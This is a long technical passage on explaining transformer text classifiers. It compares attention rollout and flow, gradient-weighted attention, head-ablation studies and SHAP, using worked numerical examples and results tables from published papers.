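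Attention flow, the other method, treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. A token's score is the most that can flow between [CLS] in the top layer and that token in the input. For "awful", the three paths carry 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, a total of 0.5. The method calculates each token's score separately, so the scores need not sum to 1.

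Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also computed gradients for this network and for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. The table gives rank correlations between these measures and the attention of [CLS] in the last layer.

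| | Verb task, token replacement | Verb task, gradients | DistilBERT sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but raw attention weights from the first layer scored 0.69 on token replacement, almost as high as rollout. For the sentiment classifier, the case closest to ordinary use, none of the methods agreed much with the gradients. That test used only 100 texts, and gradients are an imperfect measure of token importance.

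Rollout corrects for mixing but leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward parts. Its equal split between attention and the residual connection is assumed rather than measured. Its result also does not depend on which class has the highest score, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately uses "influence" only for what rollout computes, and not for how the network's vectors change.

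Flow has the same gaps and needs far more computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so making a text ten times as long multiplies the time by ten thousand. *AtMan* (2023) rejected it as too computationally demanding for large language models.

Some later methods combine these repairs. GlobEnc, which *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses to decide which words of a prompt to keep, replaces the attention weights with vector lengths that account for residual connections and normalisation. It then combines the layers by rollout. The resulting scores are still lengths, so they have no sign.

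### Attention flow as a Shapley value

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds to a game's payoff over all orders in which the players can join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, asked whether attention could also provide Shapley values. If so, it would have the same guaranteed properties, such as a value of zero for any player who never changes the payoff.

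Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Shapley values must add up to the payoff of the full group, so if a token's value were all the attention it receives, the payoff would have to be the total attention. Each token gives out exactly 1 in total, and if some tokens are absent, the others divide their attention among those that remain. Three tokens that attend to one another therefore have a payoff of 3, and any two have a payoff of 2. Each token adds exactly 1 whenever it joins, so each has a Shapley value of 1, even if one receives far more attention than another. Input tokens that receive attention without giving any would have a Shapley value of 0. In both cases, the Shapley values differ from the attention received. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a similar proof rules out rollout.

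For attention flow, the players are the tokens in a single layer, and the maximum flow is computed once for the whole network. The payoff of a group is the flow that passes through its members. No flow passes between tokens in the same layer, so removing a token from the group subtracts only its own flow. Each token therefore adds the same amount whatever order the players join in, and that amount is its Shapley value.

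The two proofs handle absent tokens differently, which weakens the contrast between their results. The first lets the remaining tokens redistribute their attention, while the second keeps the flow fixed. If we also fix the weights from [CLS] and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' weights, attention weights are Shapley values too. Any list of numbers is the set of Shapley values for a game that adds them up, so the proof for flow is no evidence that flow explains a prediction better than weights do.

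The more serious problem is that the payoff is total flow, so the Shapley guarantees apply to the flow and not to the class score. Swapping the two rows of a sentiment classifier's final layer would turn every "positive" into "negative" and the reverse, but leave all the attention weights and flows unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they say that it reflects the model's confidence. It need not, because multiplying the final layer's weights by ten would make the classifier much more confident without changing the flow. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the payoff.

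Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out a further flaw in *Generalized Attention Flow*, which is that there may be several maximum flows. If [CLS] can send out 1 unit and each of two tokens can take up to 0.8, the total is 1 whether the tokens get 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.5 each. When they set up the same flow problem in two equivalent ways, the tokens' shares differed for every sentence they tried. Abnar and Zuidema avoid this by calculating a separate maximum for each token, which is always a single number. The problem arises when one flow has to cover all tokens at once, as the Shapley result requires. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solve it by penalising flows that bring links close to their limits, which leaves exactly one best flow.

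### Weighting attention by its effect on a class

Gradients can supply the missing sign and class. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the rate at which a chosen class score changes with that weight. The third column of the opening example gives these rates, so the method recovers the contribution of −0.30 for "awful". In a real classifier, the gradient reflects everything between the head and the score, but only for small changes in the weight. If the method uses only the last layer, it also misses any information that reached [CLS] in earlier layers.

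A version called Grad-SAM covers all layers and heads but sets negative gradients to zero. When explaining the score for "positive", it would assign zero to "awful" and rank [SEP] first. If the classifier predicts "negative", "awful" may be credited properly, but any words that counted against that label are assigned zero.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, also drop the negative gradients. In their most successful method, they average the gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] over all layers and heads, then compute Shapley values. The payoff is a plain sum, so this last step changes only the scale of the scores. They tested the method on fine-tuned BERT classifiers by masking the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table shows comprehensiveness, the average fall in the output for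 the predicted class, where larger is better.

| Ranking method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Ranking tokens by attention from [CLS] beats ranking them at random, so this attention carries some information about which words matter. Weighting it by gradients brings it close to SHAP, and takes only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes. Grad-SAM, which uses the attention from all positions, does much worse. When Eggen and colleagues kept only the top tokens and masked the rest, SHAP was clearly better on IMDb and AG News and about equal on SST-2.

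Azarkhalili and Libbrecht combined gradients with flow by setting each link's capacity to the positive part of gradient times attention weight. In a similar masking test, this method did best on four of five datasets, but two older methods beat it on Yelp reviews. The gradients seem to account for most of the gain. On IMDb, plain flow scored 0.313, slightly below the 0.329 for unprocessed attention, while flow with gradient-weighted capacities scored 0.498. Rollout did worse than unprocessed attention on every dataset except IMDb, so Abnar and Zuidema's result for verbs does not carry over well to text classification.

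Other recent work compares attention with the words that people consider important. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, took news sentences in which trained annotators had highlighted the biased wording. They compared last-layer attention from [CLS], rollout and gradient-weighted attention on BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with different pretraining. No method was consistently best, though gradient weighting generally did well on BERT. (Anyone who copies their formula for rollout should note that it multiplies the layers in the opposite order to Abnar and Zuidema's, which gives different numbers.)

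Chen and colleagues also trained some classifiers to put their last-layer attention on the highlighted words, which affected accuracy only modestly. Developers can therefore train attention to look right to experts, which is a reason not to treat agreement with experts as evidence of faithfulness.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict from BERT's last-layer attention which words people would mark. People marked the training texts for hate speech, and a language model marked most of those for sentiment and grammar. People marked all the test texts. ExpNet was trained on two tasks at a time and tested on the third. On sentiment, it scored 0.398 on F1, which balances missed words against wrongly marked ones, compared with 0.350 for the best of 13 other methods. It also came first on the other two tasks.

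These scores measure plausibility, and ExpNet's design shows how much that can differ from faithfulness. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from the last layer, 12 from [CLS] to the token and 12 from the token to [CLS]. Only the weights from [CLS] can affect the label in that layer, so half of ExpNet's inputs cannot have influenced the label it explains.

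## Does changing the attention change the prediction?

A researcher can test whether an attention weight, a head or a word affected the label by changing it, rerunning the rest of the classifier and comparing the outputs. The difference is the causal contribution of the original weight, head or word relative to its replacement.

Studies of attention use three interventions of this kind. Some studies change the attention weights but leave the value vectors unchanged. Others disable a head, usually by setting its output to zero. Still others delete a word from the text and run the whole classifier on the rest.

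The invented sentiment head from the last section shows how much the results can differ. It gives a weight of 0.70 to [SEP], 0.20 to "film" and 0.10 to "awful". A full unit of weight would change the score for "positive" by 0.1 if placed on [SEP], 0.2 on "film" and −3.0 on "awful".

| Intervention | Head's effect on "positive" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | – |
| Set the weight on "awful" to 0 and rescale the others | 0.12 | +0.31 |
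| Give all three tokens equal weights | −0.90 | −0.71 |
| Set the head's output to 0 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Delete "awful" from the text | 0.37 | +0.56 |

Deleting "awful" from the text, as in the last row, also changes the value vectors at [SEP] and "film", because the earlier layers can no longer mix information about "awful" into them. We assume here that their effects per unit of weight rise to 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. Removing only the attention weight on "awful" has a smaller effect than deleting the word, because the other two positions still carry some of its negative information.

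Equal weights and a zero output change the score in opposite directions, although researchers describe both as disabling a head.

### Two premises about attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) made the best-known case against treating attention weights as reasons for a prediction. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither condition held consistently in their experiments.

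Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each position. A single attention layer gives each position one weight, and the output layer receives only the weighted sum of the vectors. They trained it on seven datasets with two labels each, and on question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

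For the first premise, they compared the attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a single word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.37 means the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance.

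| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
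| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Cells with two numbers show the average for each label. The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, so no position contains information about its neighbours. Attention agrees with the gradients much better in that model, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the BiLSTM comes from mixing information between positions.

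Kendall's tau counts the order of two unimportant words as much as the order of two important ones, so noise among the unimportant words could lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than either measure's agreement with attention. Attention may still pick out the same few top words as the other measures, which tau would not show.

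A more basic objection is that agreement between methods proves little unless one of them is known to be right. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, attributes this objection to Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. It applies more strongly to the comparison with gradients than to the comparison with leave-one-out, which directly measures how the output changes when a word is removed. A reader who takes a dark word in an attention heat map to mean "the output would change a lot without this word" is making a claim about leave-one-out, and for these BiLSTMs that claim is often wrong.

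### Other weights, same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the BiLSTM's vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in output. In one negative review, "waste" stood out in the heat map and the model's output was 0.01, close to the value for "negative". Shuffling changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

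They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69, when no word has weight in both. For many texts, they found weights whose distance from the originals was close to that maximum.

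Attention weights can change while barely changing the prediction if the vectors they average are similar. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the evidence for the prediction across the whole review, so that each position on its own would give log-odds between −4.7 and −4.5. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of its values, so any attention weights would give a probability of about 0.01.

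Jain and Wallace measured how much the predicted probability changed, which also made the search easier for confident predictions. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the log-odds by 0.70, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 moves them by only 0.04. Some of the alternative weights may therefore have changed the model's score noticeably without exceeding the limit.

The main exception was the diabetes dataset. When the model had labelled a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the label, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves to other words.

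### The replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on the first premise convincing and concentrated on the second. They pointed out that a component trained together with the rest of the model computes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights freely for each text. Nobody had shown that any working model would produce those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider them as good an explanation of the prediction as the original weights.

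That is a fair objection to calling the alternative weights explanations, but the result of the intervention still holds. If a prediction stays the same under almost any weights, the weights the model computed made little difference to it, whether or not the model could have computed others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next addressed the choice of datasets by training the same BiLSTM with equal attention weights on all positions. Its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The loss was larger for anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). They excluded the two news datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a task that does not need it. The news results are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about attention in general, but they still matter to anyone using a news classifier, because its heat maps look as informative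 as those for other tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies by chance, by training eight copies of each model from different random starting values. On SST, the copies attended to much the same words. On diabetes notes with a negative label, the copies already differed greatly, so it is less surprising that a deliberate search could find very different weights there. Each copy's weights might still be faithful to that copy, but they cannot show which words the task requires.

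Their frozen-weight test also bears on the first premise, because it is another check on whether the attention weights are meaningful. They gave a simpler model the fixed weights that the BiLSTM had computed for each text. This model processes each word without information from its neighbours. They then trained it and compared its F1 scores with those it got using other weights.

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
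|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights did best on all four datasets, so they tend to fall on words that help predict the label. That does not prove that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words. It had processed the whole text before it computed the weights, so the weights may also carry information about its prediction. For example, if it puts its weight on praise in reviews it has classified as positive and on complaints in the others, the weights give the simpler model a strong clue about the label.

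Training can also produce models whose attention is misleading while their predictions stay nearly the same.

The rest of the dispute is about what an explanation has to be. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers *an* explanation and need not be *the* explanation. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same result. Jain and Wallace had conceded that several explanations might be valid, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention.

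A heat map that could highlight "was" as easily as "waste" has failed for that review if an explanation has to identify what made the difference, but the existence of other explanations does not refute one that only has to be plausible.

### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights in a model's last attention layer correctly rank the importance of that layer's own inputs, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed.

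Serrano and Smith's datasets had five or ten labels and consisted of product, restaurant and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers. One of their models has two attention layers, the first over the words in each sentence and the second over the sentences. When they removed the sentence with the highest weight, the label changed in only about one text in ten. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing that sentence nor removing another chosen at random changed the label. This surprised them because the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer.

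The attention weights were still somewhat informative. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close. But even when the highest weight was larger by 0.4, the two removals often changed the output by nearly the same amount.

A label can stay the same after the most important sentence is removed if other sentences also support it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the one with the highest attention weight, until the label changed. They repeated this in random order, in order of the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight. If a ranking is good, the label should change after few removals.

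The attention order usually did better than a random order, but the gradient order did better still. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between positions before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

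Gradients have an advantage in this comparison because, unlike attention weights, they have a sign. Removing an item that counts against the predicted label makes the prediction less likely to change, and the gradient order leaves such items until last. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any label, which would suit attention better.

In some models, many items had to be removed before the label changed, whatever the order of removal. When a recurrent network had read the text and attention covered hundreds of words, the label often stayed the same until most of the words were removed. It changed after far fewer removals when each position had access only to its near neighbours, and after fewer still when positions did not mix information at all. In the models without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.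 In both studies, then, attention did best when each position represented only its own word.

### From one attention layer to BERT

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with a single attention layer over words or sentences. BERT has no recurrent layers, and Serrano and Smith say that models with many heads, or with attention between all positions, might behave differently.

The mixing problem applies here too, so the good results for models without mixing do not support heat maps drawn from BERT's upper layers.

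The BiLSTM correlations and removal counts do not carry over to BERT, and neither does the finding that almost any attention weights give the same prediction. In the BiLSTM, one set of weights controls everything that reaches the output. In BERT-base's last layer, twelve heads contribute to the [CLS] vector, and a residual connection adds the [CLS] vector from the previous layer. If a researcher shuffled one head's weights and the label stayed the same, the other eleven heads and the residual connection could easily be the reason. That result would be evidence against an explanation based on that head, but only weak evidence about attention as a whole.

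If a researcher changes the attention weights in an earlier layer, such as layer 3, the vectors entering layer 4 change, and so do the queries, keys and attention weights in every later layer. The researcher must either let the later weights change and measure the combined effect, or hold them fixed and put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Jain and Wallace did not face this choice because their model had no later attention layer.

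The type of task may also matter. Chaszczewicz notes that the three 2019 studies drew their conclusions from one type of task, and that Vashishth and colleagues found attention more informative in other types. A 2021 survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, reports that attention weights mattered to the model's reasoning in tasks on pairs of sequences. This is probably because a model that compares two texts has to find the matching parts, and equal weights would not help it do so. A paraphrase detector may therefore depend on its attention patterns more than a sentiment classifier does.

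### Deleting words from BERT's input

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports a removal test that included BERT. The researchers deleted words from the input itself and reran the whole classifier, so the test matches what people usually take a heat map to mean. The table gives averages over five datasets and two ways of computing attention. The last two models are non-recurrent: a convolutional network, which combines only nearby words, and a word-by-word network, which doesn't combine words at all.

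| Model below the attention layer | Label changes when the top word goes (%) | Share of words removed before the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 0.59 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 6.2 | 0.57 |
| Convolutional network | 9.3 | 0.45 |
| Word-by-word network | 8.0 | 0.41 |

BERT came last on both measures. On average, it kept its label until 59% of the words were removed, which is too many for a concise explanation. But differences between models do not depend only on the quality of their attention weights. BERT was also much more accurate on SST, for example, and a more accurate classifier may still reach the same label from the remaining words. Comparing different rankings for the same model is safer. With BERT, ordering words by gradient times attention reduced the share modestly, from 59% to 52%.

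Chrysostomou and Aletras also took these weights from a single new attention layer, which they put on top of each model to treat them all alike, rather than from BERT's own heads. They left BERT's inner attention for future work. The masking test by Eggen and colleagues, described in the previous section, did use BERT's own attention and gave similar results.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also proposed a remedy in which the classifier learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, regardless of context, and multiplies the word's attended vector by it. The simplest version reduced the share for BERT to 0.29 when words were ranked by gradient times attention, with little change in accuracy. A more elaborate version, which applies a convolutional network to the word vectors, did not help BERT. Both versions require training a modified classifier, so they cannot improve the explanations of a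 classifier already in use.

### What fine-tuning does to attention patterns

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven tasks, including SST-2 and several that compare two texts. They measured how similar each head's attention weights were before and after fine-tuning. In six of the seven tasks, attention weights changed most in the last two layers.

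Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on SST-2 from 49.1%, which is about chance, to 92%. A copy fine-tuned from random parameters instead of pretrained ones reached 80.5%. From such comparisons, they concluded that the last two layers hold the task-specific features that account for the gain, while earlier layers supply more general information. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning also changes the value vectors, the feed-forward parts and the classification layer. Any of these could produce most of the improvement without much change in attention.

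They expected fine-tuned heads to concentrate on words that matter for the task, such as negations. Some heads did attend more to negations or nouns than before, but this attention was negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. In the last layer, [CLS] attended most to [SEP] in four of the tasks and mostly to punctuation in the other three. A user who selects the last-layer [CLS] row of a fine-tuned classifier in BertViz should expect to see a similar pattern.

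Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether the patterns mattered by disabling heads one at a time. They gave every token the same weight, so the disabled head still passed on an average of the value vectors. This is comparable to Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weight baseline, except that they did not retrain the model afterwards.

Disabling certain heads raised accuracy in every task. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the task. Disabling all twelve heads of the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one text follows from another. On two of the larger datasets, disabling a layer could lower accuracy by up to 0.2 points.

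Some of these gains are probably luck. The best of 144 small random changes will usually look like an improvement, and 3.2 points on RTE is only about nine of the 277 pairs in its validation set. Luck is less likely to explain why disabling a head at random helped on average on RTE and one paraphrase dataset. At the least, many of the learned patterns are unnecessary for the task.

Two heads they found in pretrained BERT show why it is better to test the effect of disabling a head before interpreting a picture of its attention. These heads tended to link a word to the participants in the event it describes, as from "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated." Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks, even though their attention appears to reflect the sentence's meaning.

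In the other case, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads first and looked at the attention weights afterwards. Disabling heads showed that two of the tasks relied on the same pair, one in the second layer and one in the fourth (head 11 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 3 in BertViz's numbering). Both heads attended strongly to words that appeared in both texts, so the researchers inferred that matching words is a good strategy for these tasks. The visualisation was useful here because they already knew that the heads affected the result.

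### How many heads a classifier needs

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, disabled heads more completely by setting their outputs to zero. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and found that removing a single head usually had little effect on accuracy. They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

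To remove heads from all layers together, they needed an order. They multiplied each head's output by a switch ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and computed

importance of head h = average over texts of |∂(error) / ∂ξ(h)|

The bars take the absolute value. Without them, a head that helps with one text and does equal harm with another would have an importance of zero. Michel and colleagues then removed the least important heads first. Accuracy held until they had removed about 40% of the heads on MNLI, 50% on a paraphrase dataset and 60% on SST-2, then fell sharply.

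Removing a head can leave the predicted label unchanged only because other heads have the same effect. Suppose a text would have log-odds of −1 for "positive" without two of the heads, and each of them adds 2. With both heads, the log-odds are 3 and the probability of "positive" is 0.95. Removing one head lowers the probability to 0.73, which doesn't change the label. Removing both lowers it to 0.27, and the label becomes "negative". A test that removed one head at a time and counted correct labels would score both heads as useless.

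Accuracy over a whole dataset can also hide effects on single texts, because removing a head that corrects ten predictions and spoils ten others leaves accuracy unchanged. A better measure for explaining one prediction is how far the log-odds for that text move. Heads that matter for one set of texts do tend to matter for others. When Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head test on MNLI texts from other sources, the effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 with the effects on the original texts.

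Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found clearer roles for the heads that a model does need. They studied models that translate from English, focusing on the 48 heads in the part of each model that reads the source sentence. Removing 38 of these heads from the English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest as others were removed mostly attended to neighbouring words or to grammatically related ones, such as a verb's object.

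Voita and colleagues continued to train that part of the network while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could compensate. Their result shows how few heads are enough after this adjustment, and Michel and colleagues' lower figures are a better guide to how many can be removed from a finished classifier. Translating a sentence also requires identifying its object, which a sentiment classifier can often do without. This may be why the heads with appealing patterns mattered in translation but not in Kovaleva and colleagues' tests.

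Voita and colleagues also compared each head's importance with how strongly it concentrated on one token. More important heads usually concentrated more strongly, but the most important head in the first layer was an exception. It attended to the rarest words in the sentence, and its largest weights were low on average, so someone looking for strong lines in an attention visualisation would have missed it.

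### Interventions on heads since 2025

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the surplus of heads. It analyses a simplified model in which the relevant token carries a small number of hidden features. After training, about one head per feature is enough, and removing the rest causes little loss. With the usual softmax, heads that don't focus on the relevant token must attend to irrelevant ones, which adds noise. If something similar happens in BERT, it would help explain why disabling a head can improve accuracy.

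A head may also help with some inputs and interfere with others. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work by Nam and colleagues, who trained an adjustable gate on each head to find out which heads help and which interfere. They found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads, so a single importance score per head doesn't fully describe that effect.

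Most of the newer experiments use large generative models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes work by Basile and colleagues, who identified heads by the kind of words their outputs favour and then rescaled those outputs. When they reversed the sign of the outputs from heads associated with colour, a model that describes images stopped mentioning colours. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. Disabling heads associated with countries hurt answers about geography but not other answers.

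That selectivity is stronger evidence than a fall in overall accuracy, because damage to a random part of the network would probably hurt all kinds of answers. Basile and colleagues also chose the heads by what they write into the network rather than where they attend, so the attention pictures played no part in the result. A small fine-tuned classifier may not have equally specialised heads, but the same kind of test would work on one.

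Kadem and Zheng write that 70% to 90% of BERT's heads are removable, and cite Michel and colleagues, whose own figures for BERT are 40% to 60%. Kadem and Zheng's cautions about the method are more useful. Setting a head's output to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, and any errors may come from that state rather than from the loss of the head's information. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some heads may become active only when another is disabled, which makes the disabled head look less important than it normally is. If a head does several jobs, disabling it may show that the head is important but not which job mattered for the text in question.

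## What SHAP computes for a word and for a phrase

Removing one word at a time from a text can mislead in the same way as disabling one attention head at a time. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough for a "positive" label, removing just one of them from a review that contains both leaves the label unchanged, so neither seems to matter. SHAP avoids this by averaging what a word adds to different combinations of the other words.

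The average comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earn together. In SHAP, the players are the tokens of the text. The payoff of a group of tokens is the classifier's output when only those tokens are present, minus the base value, which is the output when every token is masked. The SHAP values also depend on what the software replaces a masked token with.

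### One sentence in six orders

Suppose a text consists of the words "not very good", each a single token. The invented numbers below are a classifier's log-odds for "positive", relative to the base value.

| Words present | Log-odds above the base value |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 4 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −6 |
| very, good | 5 |
| not, very, good | −2 |

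The classifier treats "not good" as strongly negative and "not very good" as mildly negative, as most readers would.

The Shapley calculation adds the words one at a time. If "not" comes first, it lowers the log-odds from 0 to −1. Adding "very" next changes nothing, and adding "good" last lowers the log-odds from −1 to −2. Three words can be added in six orders, and each word's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all six.

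| Order of joining | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −7 | 0 | 5 |
| good, not, very | −10 | 4 | 4 |
| good, very, not | −7 | 1 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−4.5** | **1.5** | **1.0** |

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, because 10 words have more than 3.6 million. Many orders repeat the same comparison, though. "Good" joins after both other words in two of the six orders, and it makes no difference which of them came first. The usual formula therefore goes through the combinations S of the other words. With M words in the text and v for the payoff, the value of word i is

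φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every S without i

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those words come before i. For "good", the fraction is 1/3 when no other word is present, 1/6 when only "very" or only "not" is present, and 1/3 when both are. The SHAP value of "good" is 4/3 + 5/6 − 5/6 − 1/3 = 1.0, as before.

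Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula when they describe earlier methods. (The version in their main theorem counts word i as part of S without adjusting the factorials, so its weights are wrong.)

### Why "good" gets a positive value

A SHAP plot of this text would show "good" in the colour for words that raise the score, even though adding "good" to "not very" lowers the log-odds from −1 to −2.

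Both results are correct. "Good" joins before "not" in three of the six orders and adds 4 or 5 each time. In the other three, it joins after "not" and subtracts 1 or 5. The gains outweigh the losses, so the average is positive. But the gains come entirely from versions of the text in which "not" is masked, and the actual text contains "not".

The leave-one-out value, which compares the full text with the same text without that word, is −1 for "good", 4 for "very" and −7 for "not". This value, not the SHAP value, measures what "good" does in this sentence with the other words in place.

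However, leave-one-out values do not divide the prediction among the words. Here they add up to −4, but the total to divide is −2. They also fail on "superb" and "brilliant" if either word alone raises the log-odds by 3 and adding the other has no further effect. Both words then have a leave-one-out value of 0, while SHAP gives each 1.5.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva warn in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that for some models, even exactly computed SHAP values mislead about which inputs have more influence. The invented classifier is a mild example, because "very" has a higher SHAP value than "good" even though "very" has no effect on its own and "good" is the only word that can make the text positive.

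### The conditions behind the formula

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output minus the base value. In the example, −4.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = −2.
- **Symmetry:** if two words add the same amount to every combination of the remaining words, they get the same value.
- **Null player:** a word that never changes the output, whatever else is present, gets zero. "Very" does not qualify, because it adds 4 to "not good".
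- **Additivity:** if an output is the sum of two others, each word's value is the sum of its values for those two.

In a classifier with two labels, the log-odds are the difference between the two class scores. By additivity, a word's value for the log-odds is therefore its value for the "positive" score minus its value for the "negative" one.

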